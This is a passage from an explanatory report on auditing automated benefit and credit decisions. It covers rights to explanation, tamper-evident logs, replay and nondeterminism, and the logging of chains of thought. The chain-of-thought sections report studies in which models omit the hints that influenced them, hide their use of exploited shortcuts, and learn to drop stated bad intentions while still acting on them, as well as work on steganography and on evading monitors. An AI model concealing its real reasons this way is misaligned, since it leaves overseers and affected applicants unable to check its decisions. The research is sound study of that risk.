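It also leaves people partly dependent on others to verify an explanation. An expert for the Viennese court wanted the customer to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. The Court of Justice didn't require all this. National law can't impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, but if a company objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person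 may see. A judge might therefore be able to confirm an explanation that the customer has to take on trust.

### The AI Act and American credit notices

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a caseworker was involved. The decision must significantly affect her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, she can obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken".

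Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation. The main elements would presumably include the council's stated ground for refusing her, but the article doesn't require that ground to be a good one or mention access to the evidence. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

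It is less clear when the right takes effect in practice. Under the amended *Article 113*, the AI Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and the delay for high-risk systems covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, so formally it already applies. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the rules that classify systems as high-risk among those delayed, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Until then, a council could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. The applicant could reply that legislators could have postponed Article 86 but didn't.

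In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its specific reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender can't just tell her that she failed to reach the qualifying score. This adverse-action notice explains the decision but doesn't have to show that the reasons were good.

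If the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to identify the agency that supplied it, and the applicant can get a free copy and dispute any errors. This helps the applicant correct a wrong fact in the report, but not obtain a rival model's prediction, which neither this Act nor the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to disclose. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act wouldn't cover a hardship grant, because a grant isn't credit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might, since it also applies to jobs, insurance and some government benefits, but only if the refusal relied on a report from such an agency.

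## Logs that reveal alteration, and replaying a decision

A person who contests a decision usually depends on records that the other side keeps and could change. Suppose the hardship applicant appeals because the council counted her child's money. Before the hearing, an official edits the log to show the 1,100 euros in a second account of her own. The total is still 6,300 euros, and the refusal now looks correct.

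The council can't rule out such edits, but it can make them detectable with a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short code called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit hash whatever the file's length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

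### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the program joins the two pieces before hashing them. The table shows what the official's edit does to a log with four entries. The four-character hashes are only illustrations.

| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
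|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant's account: 5,200 euros | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2 | Child's account: 1,100 euros (the official changes "Child's" to "Applicant's second") | 9c07 | d2e8 |
| 3 | Language model drafts a refusal | 71be | 05f3 |
| 4 | Caseworker approves the refusal | e640 | b81c |

The record in entry 3 is unchanged, but the entry's hash is different because it covers the hash of entry 2. The hash of entry 4 changes for the same reason, and so would the hashes of any later entries. If the official edits only the record in entry 2, anyone who recomputes that entry's hash gets d2e8 but finds 9c07 in the log. If she replaces that hash too, the recomputed hash of entry 3 no longer matches the one in the log.

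But she can recompute the rest of the chain in moments, and the new log will be internally consistent. To detect the change, someone outside the council must already hold the latest hash, e640. An ombudsman could hold it without seeing any applications. If he later recomputes the chain and gets b81c, he knows that someone changed the log, though not which entry. The council's own signature is no substitute, because the council could also sign the rewritten chain.

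The hash protects entries only once it has been sent outside the council. If the council sends it every evening, an official can still edit that day's entries in the afternoon. An outside hash also proves that an entry existed by a certain date. If a council is accused of inventing its reasons after the decision, a hash sent the same day would show that the caseworker had already written them down.

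The chain wouldn't show that what she wrote was true. If she recorded that she had read the bank statements when she hadn't, the chain would protect that false entry just as it would a true one. It also couldn't reveal a refusal that nobody logged.

Many agents lack even this much protection. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) lists the lack of signed action logs and tamper-evident audit trails among the gaps in current AI governance. It proposes such records for human approvals too, so a log would include a doctor's decision to accept, change or reject an agent's treatment advice.

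### Merkle trees

To check that her record is in a hash chain, the applicant needs every later record to get from her entry to the latest hash, and those records are other people's applications. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program hashes each record, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing until one hash is left, called the root, which the ombudsman holds.

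Suppose the log contains eight records and hers is the third. The council gives her three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. She hashes her own record and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final hash matches the root, the log contains her record exactly as she has it.

Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so proving that one record is among a million takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes with SHA-256. She has to get the root from the ombudsman, though, because the council could build a separate tree just to show her.

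### Proving a computation without disclosing the model

A log may name version 3 of the risk model, but if the supplier keeps the model secret, an auditor can't tell whether version 3 produced the score. A cryptographic commitment lets the supplier commit to a model without disclosing it. The supplier joins the model file to a long random number, hashes the result and publishes the hash. The supplier then can't pass off another model as the original. The random number stops outsiders from confirming guesses about the contents. This matters most for short records, such as a savings balance, because someone could otherwise hash every plausible figure and look for a match.

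A zero-knowledge proof can then connect the commitment to a particular output. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, it shows that the supplier has a model that matches the published commitment and turns this applicant's data into a score of 0.62. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the data and the score without seeing the model. Kroll and his co-authors proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs in 2017 so that an authority could prove it had applied its rules consistently.

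The proof doesn't show that the data were correct or that 0.62 is a sensible score. If a model makes random choices, as language models often do, the supplier also has to commit to the source of randomness in advance. Otherwise the supplier could rerun the model until it gave the answer they wanted, and then prove that one.

Producing these proofs takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove an output from a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a council that sent 200 refusals a month, with one proof for each, would need at most 50 hours of computing a month. That seems manageable, but a company that answers millions of questions a day could hardly prove every answer. Newer systems may be faster, but the largest commercial models are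 also much bigger. Proving an output from the council's risk model should take far less computing, because even Rotterdam's model needed at most 4,500 comparisons.

### What the council must store to replay a decision

An auditor with access to the model can run the decision again. *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (Stoica, Song and colleagues, 2017) argued that explaining decisions requires systems that can record and faithfully replay computations. It also called for replaying decisions with altered inputs. For example, to find out why a security camera raised a false alarm, an engineer could mask parts of the video and see which masks stop the alarm.

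For the hardship refusal, a replay needs at least the following:

| Item | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A newer model under the same product name may answer differently |
| Full prompt, including the supplier's instructions | The supplier may since have changed how the model should add up savings |
| Settings, such as temperature, length limit and random seed | The software may choose different words |
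| Retrieved passages, word for word | The council may have revised its guidance |
| Results from tools, such as a bank query | The balances will probably have changed |
| Software version and hardware | Small rounding differences may change the answer |

People who keep good records may still forget the last item, because it seems to have nothing to do with the decision.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

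A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice of token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

Replaying a decision often doesn't produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes a test that sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

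The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a replayed request can get a different answer mainly because servers process several people's requests together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently depending on the size of the batch. This can change the results slightly. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can put the other one ahead, and the rest of the answer then follows from that token. The wording of the applicant's refusal could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment. Many engineers instead blame the chips,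 whose many cores run in parallel and may finish in a different order each time, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result each time.

The researchers fixed this by rewriting the relevant calculations so that the order of addition stays the same for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. They measured the slowdown on a smaller model, which normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. It took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version, about 62 per cent longer than normal.

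Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are true, but such variation isn't always harmless. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip can significantly change a model's answers. Models that write out long reasoning are especially vulnerable, because a small difference early on can change the reasoning that follows and affect accuracy. In the council's case, such a difference might decide whether the model counts the child's account.

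### Cheaper repeatability, and whether to believe it

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, have since cut the overhead of making answers repeatable to about 34 per cent. However, *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of eleven needed a repeatable answer, the server had to process the whole batch the slower way, and its output fell by 56 per cent. The paper proposes running all requests normally, then checking only those that need to be repeatable and redoing them if necessary.

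*CoRun* (2026) controls the size and shape of the batches instead, and reports 15 to 324 per cent more output than the approach that fixes every calculation. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its repeatable version took only about 1.8 per cent longer to answer. These are the developers' own measurements under different conditions, so they don't establish which system is most efficient, but they suggest that repeatable answers would be practical for a council's decisions about benefits.

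SGLang and vLLM both offer modes meant to make a model's output deterministic, but an organization should test them before relying on them to replay a decision. *Vosti* (2026) defines a deterministic system as one that produces exactly the same scores for every token whenever the model, configuration, prompt and sampling state are the same. Both modes failed to meet that standard when the researchers varied how the server processed requests. Different scores can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied.

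The test determines what an auditor can conclude from a replay. An ordinary server may give a different answer even if nobody has tampered with the log, but on a server that reliably repeats its answers, a different answer means that something has changed, perhaps the model or one of the stored inputs. If no such server is available, the auditor can feed the recorded answer back through the model and check whether each token had the highest score or a score very close to it. A long run of unlikely tokens would be suspicious.

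Repeatability also strengthens the test of setting the child's account to zero, because server load can no longer be the cause of a changed answer. The council should still try a few variations, since an irrelevant change in wording might affect the model's answer just as much.

### When the provider retires the model

Commercial providers regularly withdraw older models. Once the provider withdraws the council's language model, nobody outside the company can replay the refusal, even if the council kept every item in the table. The council could send the same prompt to the replacement, but the answer would only show what the replacement does.

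An auditor can still check the result against the bank statements and the guidance, but she can no longer test whether the child's account caused the refusal. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't solve this, because it applies to the logs and not to the model.

The council could use a model with public weights and store its own copy, along with the software and a hash of the weights to prove that the copy is unchanged. It would also need access to suitable hardware. If it prefers a commercial model, it could negotiate a right to have old decisions rerun for as long as people can appeal them. At the very least, it should ask for advance notice of a model's retirement and rerun any disputed cases before that date.

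### Replaying an agent

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. If the council's agent queries a bank and sends letters, a replay must use the bank's stored answers and must not send the letters again. The replay can also depart from the original. If the model requests a document it didn't request the first time, there is no stored result, and the replay has to stop or continue with made-up data.

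An agent's record should also include its permissions. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten AI governance practitioners, who wanted to know what an agent had access to when it made a decision. One worried that an employee with access to health records could create an agent and share it with a colleague, who would then see the records too. In the paper's survey of 370 executives, 76.1 per cent rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical. Both researchers work for Credo AI, an AI governance company.

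Chaduvula and colleagues recommend packaging an agent's explanation with the trace behind it and some evidence of its reliability, such as whether a replay gives the same result. In their experiments they graded traces but didn't report any replays. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, the agent succeeded in 73.5 per cent of the runs in which it kept track of the facts, and in 37.5 per cent of those in which the grader found that it had lost track. They call this a 49 per cent reduction, which is a relative figure. The absolute difference is 36 percentage points.

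The percentages imply 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper's results list 28 and 22. Runs with a tool error succeeded more often than runs without one, possibly because the agent was attempting something more complex in those runs. So the grades can help an engineer decide where to look, but they don't prove what caused a failure.

### Turning a trace into an explanation

The simplest way to explain a long trace is to give it to a language model and ask for a summary. Vineis and colleagues tested a more careful method:

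1. A program converts the trace into a standard list of steps and separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. A language model divides the task into requirements that someone could check one by one.
3. At each step, the language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled and points to the evidence in the trace.
4. Ordinary code rejects pointers to evidence that doesn't exist or is of the wrong kind, then compares the agent's behaviour with the remaining evidence.
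5. A language model writes the explanation from the resulting report, without adding anything else.

The comparison in the fourth step is the most useful part. One requirement in the hardship case would be to establish whether a child's account counts as the parent's savings. If the agent adds the 1,100 euros and nothing in the trace addresses that question, the report labels the requirement "ungrounded". If the search returned a passage that excludes children's savings and the agent still treated the question as open, the label is "missed external evidence". With either label, a caseworker would know what to check before sending the letter.

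The researchers collected 548 traces from agents answering questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of them, a person read the trace and wrote a reference report. The method's reports matched the reference on 81.6 per cent of the requirements across all steps, compared with 6.1 per cent when a language model filled in the same kind of report in one go. Any error about a requirement, including a wrong pointer, made the whole item wrong, so the low score doesn't mean that 94 per cent of what the language model wrote was false.

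People also preferred the finished explanations to direct summaries of the same traces, rating them better in 80 of 104 comparisons, equal in 23 and worse in one. A language model used as a judge gave ratings that were much too high, and identified only 11 of the 33 explanations that people had rated as poor overall. When it was given the structured report for comparison, it identified 14 of the 16 explanations that people considered unfaithful to the trace.

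This is good evidence that the intermediate report helps, although the human ratings cover only 12 questions. The explanations are faithful to the trace, which is weaker than being faithful to the model, because a trace doesn't establish that a passage caused the action that followed it. Any unlogged step will also be missing from the explanation.

### Recording reasons as the system runs

A designer can instead make the system record its reasons as it decides. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes TRACE, a framework for robots that links each action to the sensor readings behind it and stores the alternatives the robot considered. In one example, a warehouse robot stops because a pedestrian is 1.5 metres away. TRACE also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the pedestrian had been at least 2 metres away. This kind of record is close to level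 4 for investigators in IEEE 7001.

Temel tested TRACE only on 500 decisions by a simulated robot. The software linked 98.6 per cent of the factors in those decisions to sensor evidence. It recorded the action, the alternatives and the reason in 98.1 per cent of cases, but Temel also reports that 23 of the 500 records were incomplete, which would make the figure 95.4 per cent.

Neither number is strong evidence about real robots, because Temel chose how often the simulated parts would fail. For example, the simulation cut off 2 per cent of the written reasons and corrupted 3 per cent of the links to evidence. The comparison with LIME and SHAP is weaker still, because Temel estimated their scores from their design instead of running them.

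The framework would also need a lot of storage on a large scale. Temel estimates that 100,000 robots making ten decisions a second would produce more than 30 million gigabytes of records in six months before compression. The council makes far fewer decisions and could easily store a reason for each one. But the 98.1 per cent figure only measures whether a reason is in the log, so a robot that recorded a false reason every time could score 100 per cent.

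## Logging a model's chain of thought

Many language models already write something that looks like reasoning before they answer, whereas a robot records its reasons only if a designer builds that in. The council's software logs this chain of thought by saving it with the prompt and the answer. For the hardship refusal, the log entry would contain the application, the guidance the search returned, the draft letter, and a few paragraphs in which the model adds 1,100 euros to 5,200 and compares the total with the limit.

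The log entry should include the number of tokens as well as the usual details, such as the model's name and the time. Young (2026) stored all of these for each of 41,832 runs in *Lie to Me*, a test of 12 language models. An auditor can use the token count to see how much the model wrote, even if she can't read the text. In a sample response from OpenAI's documentation, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer never sees.

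An agent's software has to save the reasoning text at every step. According to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, the company's system discards the reasoning after each turn of a conversation and carries forward only the inputs and outputs.

### Raw text or a summary

A council that pays for a commercial model may not be able to log the model's chain of thought, because the largest providers give customers only a summary of it.

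Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that no setting returns the raw text of Claude's chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but the newer Claude models return no readable reasoning unless the customer changes the default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, which dates from when GPT-5.5 was the recommended model, describes a similar arrangement. Google offers summaries of the "raw thoughts" of its Gemini models. The raw text is available from models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks firms that host its open models to return the raw text by default, although its own hosted models don't.

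| Model | What a customer can log |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude | A summary by another model, and an encrypted copy of the full text |
| OpenAI's hosted models | A summary, on request, and an encrypted copy of the full text |
| Google's Gemini | A summary, on request |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss and many other open-weight models | The raw text |

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) mentions two reasons why providers withhold the full chain of thought: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

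A summary of the chain of thought can also introduce errors. Suppose the model writes that the guidance doesn't mention children's accounts, that the money could be counted or left out, and that it will count the money because parents usually control it. The summary might read "Added both accounts and compared the total with the savings limit." That sentence is true, but it leaves out the doubt, which is what a caseworker most needed to see. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer can't check this without the original.

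The encrypted copy might help, because the council can store it even though it can't read it. Its purpose is to let a customer continue a conversation by sending it back to Anthropic's servers, which decrypt it. A council that wanted an auditor to read the text would therefore have to negotiate for access, preferably before the provider retires the model. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the letter isn't a dependable way around this restriction, because several of the newer Claude models may refuse.

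Reasoning can be missing from a log even if nobody deleted it. The developer may have kept the default setting, or the model may have skipped reasoning because the request was simple. If an agent's software switches reasoning on or off mid-task, Anthropic's system turns it off for that request without reporting an error. The council should record its settings along with the text so an auditor can tell these cases apart.

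### How the text can be unfaithful

Davies and Bearman describe three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may in effect settle on an answer first and write the reasons afterwards. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or the wording may carry information that an ordinary reader can't see, which is called steganography.

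No single test detects all of these, and each of the tests that researchers use can mislead in its own way.

### Planting a hint

The most common test adds a hint to a question and looks at whether the text mentions it. A researcher first runs the question without the hint, then with it. If the answer changes to the one the hint suggests, the hint presumably influenced the model, and a faithful text should acknowledge this. The result is an acknowledgement rate:

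acknowledgement rate = (answers that the hint changed, with a text that acknowledges it) ÷ (all answers that the hint changed)

Suppose the council takes 200 old applications that the language model approved and adds a line to each saying that a senior caseworker expects a refusal. The model now refuses 40 of them, and in 30 of those its chain of thought gives the caseworker's opinion as a reason. The acknowledgement rate is 30/40, or 75 per cent. The other 160 applications don't count because the added line didn't change the decision.

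The council should also run the original applications several times without the hint to see how often the decision changes by chance. If eight of the ten refusals with no acknowledgement were chance variation, the true acknowledgement rate would be 30 out of 32, or about 94 per cent.

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used this approach on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks. By Young's account, they added misleading features to the prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers or a suggestion from an authority. These features systematically shifted the models' answers but weren't mentioned in their written reasoning.

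Those models wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Later "reasoning models" are trained to write long chains of thought, but these can still be unfaithful. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a caseworker shouldn't take length as a sign of candour.

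Chen and colleagues also rewarded models during training for exploiting the hints. The models used the hints more, but mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Measurements from 2026

Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models from nine developers. Each of the 498 questions had four possible answers, and every hint pointed to a wrong one. Five of the six kinds of hint were written messages. The sixth rearranged the options, and Young left it out of the comparison between hints. Models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 of the 29,880 runs with written hints, about a third.

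Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, he had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, he searched for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and passed the remaining texts to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
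| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

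By Claude Sonnet 4's judgement, the rates are lowest for hints that put social pressure on the model and highest for hints that involve cheating. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations. If so, this is a problem for the council, because most of what could improperly influence a benefits decision doesn't look like cheating.

Whether a chain of thought acknowledges the professor hint depends on how acknowledgement is measured. The text could mention the professor's opinion, work through the problem at length, and present the same answer as an independent conclusion. The phrase search would count that as an acknowledgement, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint probably wouldn't. Both measures are reasonable, but an applicant can learn what decided her case only from the stricter one.

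The ranking of the models doesn't look very stable to me across the two methods, although Young says it is. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one method and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale does well on both, though (89.9 and 97.6 per cent), and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last on both (39.7 and 37.1 per cent). Size is a poor guide to a model's score, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge.

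DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. Young gives several possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. These rates are good evidence that models often leave out what influenced their answers, but the exact figures are a poor guide to how another model would perform on benefit claims.

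The test may be too strict, since Zaman and Srivastava, whom Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without explicitly mentioning the hint. It may also be too lenient, because Young used only harmful hints, which pointed to wrong answers, so it didn't measure how often models acknowledge a shortcut to the right one. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time.

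There is a strong case for saving the reasoning as well as the answer. A rough keyword count found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply to an exam question has no obvious place for a remark about a professor. Whatever the cause, a council that kept only the letters would lose most of these mentions.

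### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

In another test, a researcher deletes the end of the reasoning or inserts a mistake, then makes the model answer from the edited text. In the hardship case, someone could change the total from 6,300 to 5,900 euros halfway through. If the model still refuses on the ground of savings, the refusal didn't depend on the total in the way the reasoning suggested.

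In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how far Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, adding mistakes to it and paraphrasing it. The dependence varied a great deal from task to task, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another. A council using a model for benefit decisions would have to run the test on those decisions rather than rely on a supplier's results for mathematics problems.

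If removing part of a model's chain of thought doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that part. The removed text may still be accurate, since people can accurately describe their reasons after making up their minds. If the answer changes, the text affects the result but may not describe how the model reached it, since the model might need the additional tokens more than what the words say. Paraphrasing helps detect steganography, which is hiding information in the text. If rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording probably carried extra information.

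Customers of the big commercial providers can't run these tests because they never receive the model's raw reasoning. They can't substitute their own text either. Anthropic, for example, requires them to return reasoning unmodified when an agent uses tools, and ignores any text they write into an empty reasoning field. The council would need an open-weight model or a provider willing to run the test for it.

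### Changing the postcode

Even if the council sees only the model's answers, it can change an input that should be irrelevant and check whether the answer changes. A logged chain of thought also lets it check whether the model's stated reasoning changes with the answer.

Suppose the guidance doesn't mention children's accounts. The council runs the applicant's file 20 times with her real postcode, and the model refuses her 17 times. In 20 more runs with a postcode from a wealthier district and everything else the same, it refuses her four times. The text lists total savings of 6,300 euros in the refusals, above the limit, and 5,200 euros of her own in the approvals, below it. The postcode doesn't appear in any of the 40 texts.

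Each text would satisfy a caseworker who read only that one. The savings may be part of the real cause, because the model would probably approve her at both addresses if the child's account were empty. But the texts leave out what led the model to count the child's money.

Real cases may be more like the postcode than like a planted message about a professor. A postcode doesn't name an answer, so there is no obvious sentence in which a model would acknowledge it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* and similar recent work look for influences that models fail to mention, and *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that chains of thought can also be unfaithful in ordinary use, without a planted hint. They distinguish acknowledging a hint from being faithful in general, and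 a model could reliably acknowledge hints and still be unfaithful in general.

Knowing which inputs to change is difficult. A tester may think to change the postcode but overlook a phrase in the applicant's covering letter that has a similar effect.

### Is it an explanation at all?

The failed tests support a position that Barez and colleagues (2025) state in their paper's title, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. A chain of thought can read well even if it omits the deciding factor, and its reader can't tell when it is wrong. Someone who sees only a surrogate model's explanation of their case has the same problem.

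On the other side, Korbak and 40 co-authors (2025) call the chance to monitor models through their chains of thought "a new and fragile opportunity". The main argument is that a typical language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a problem takes more steps than that, the model has to write its intermediate results in the text and read them back, so it relies on the text to reach its answer. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind state their finding in the title of their paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

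I find this argument convincing for hard problems, but the hardship decision isn't one. A current model can easily add two balances and compare the total with 6,000 without writing anything, and perhaps it can form a view about children's accounts that way too. The chain of thought is therefore least dependable in the routine cases that a council handles most often. It deserves more trust when the model has to average three years of irregular income.

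The range of problems that need written steps is also shrinking. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable through its chain of thought than earlier models, and could do many more tasks without one. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though it says the chain of thought remains legible and informative. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its audits of Claude, though the trend is improving in its more powerful models.

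These are mostly the companies' own evaluations, and each company uses different methods. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three companies reports a full set of faithfulness tests. They want each company to publish results from tests with hints, corrupted reasoning and paraphrases, before and after the final stages of training, and to let qualified outsiders check the results.

The comparison before and after training matters because training can make the chain of thought look better without improving the model. If a supplier penalised its model for mentioning postcodes, the model might learn to leave them out but still use them. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this kind of effect when they penalised a model during training for expressing bad intentions. A council that finds an embarrassing sentence in the log should ask the supplier to fix the decision rather than just train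 the model to omit such sentences.

Much of the disagreement arises because the text is used both to find problems across many cases and to check a single decision. The first use can tolerate some misses. Suppose a postcode improperly affects ten refusals in every hundred, and the text mentions it in seven of those ten. An auditor who read all the texts would find seven bad decisions, which is very useful for monitoring. Three of the 93 refusals with clean texts would still be bad. A clean text thus lowers the chance of a problem from 10 per cent to about 3 per cent, but an applicant still can't be sure that her own refusal was sound. If the text mentioned the postcode in only two of the ten cases, eight of the remaining 98 refusals would be bad, and a clean text would offer little reassurance.

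### What displayed reasoning does to readers

People may believe a chain of thought because it looks like thinking. According to Vineis and colleagues, Ehsan and co-authors (2026) warn that displaying it can create an "illusion of explainability" and want explanations that help people understand a decision rather than just show the reasoning text.

The way providers present the text could mislead readers. Anthropic tells developers to read the thinking blocks "to see the model's reasoning", though the same page explains that another model wrote the text in them. OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for the question "What is the capital of France?". The summary is a first-person paragraph about how straightforward the question is and how nice it might be to add a hint of the city's charm, while the answer is one plain sentence. A reader could easily feel that she had watched someone deliberate,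 although the model presumably needed no deliberation to produce "Paris".

A logged chain of thought can also be too hard for people to follow. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed plain-language interpretations next to extracts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because the originals were too hard to read. Readers who need such interpretations are again relying on a summary. Davies and Bearman propose having a language model, calibrated against human ratings, score legibility from 0 to 4.

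Developers often use one language model to monitor another's reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that a biased argument in that reasoning can also mislead the monitor, even when the first model isn't trying to evade it. They recommend testing monitors with the model's actions alone, its reasoning alone, and both. Comparing the results shows how much the reasoning helps the monitor.

A council could run the same comparison on its caseworkers by planting 30 errors in old files. Half the caseworkers would get the documents and the draft letter, and the other half would also get the chain of thought. If the first group caught 24 errors and the second caught 18, the chain of thought would be making caseworkers worse at catching errors, and they should see it only after they have reached their own view. The chain of thought could just as well help them catch more errors, since one that openly weighs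 up the child's account would direct their attention to the right question.

### Using the log for the hardship refusal

A logged chain of thought can suggest a justification, but a caseworker still has to examine and adopt it. The log is more useful for revealing bad reasons. If it contains a sentence such as "applicants from this district often understate their savings", the letter should not be sent, even though nobody can be certain that the sentence affected the result.

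An auditor can search thousands of texts for sentences like that one and compare what the model wrote with what the system did. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking every stated intention to the tool call and result that followed, because reasoning text is a self-report, and a retrieved document or a tool's result may have influenced the decision more than the text indicates. If the model wrote that it had checked the bank statements but the log contains no query to the bank, the auditor has found a fault without needing to know how the model works.

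She should be careful not to treat the model's text as evidence for itself. In Vineis and colleagues' method for agents' traces, a requirement is "self grounded" if only the agent's own output supports it, and the method classes this as consistent behaviour. An agent that wrote "the guidance counts children's accounts" without retrieving any such passage could get that label. For a benefits decision, I would treat the label as a warning.

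An auditor may also struggle to get access to the raw chain of thought. The non-profit evaluator METR has received raw chains of thought from developers under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman want similar access for governments and accredited researchers. A local auditor looking at one council's refusals is unlikely to get this access from a commercial provider, so she would have to work from summaries unless the council chose an open-weight model.

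For the applicant, the chain of thought is mainly useful for finding points to check or challenge. The refusal letter gives her total savings as 6,300 euros. The chain of thought might show that the model counted the child's account because it assumed she could withdraw the money, which she can rebut with the trust deed. The text would be useful even if it were only partly faithful to the model's reasoning, because she can correct a false assumption in the council's file.

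The council can't use the same text as a defence against a charge of discrimination. One would expect the chain of thought to mention only savings whether or not the applicant's address counted against her. If she suspects that it did, she would do better to ask the council to rerun her application with a different postcode.

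## Tracing an answer to retrieved sources

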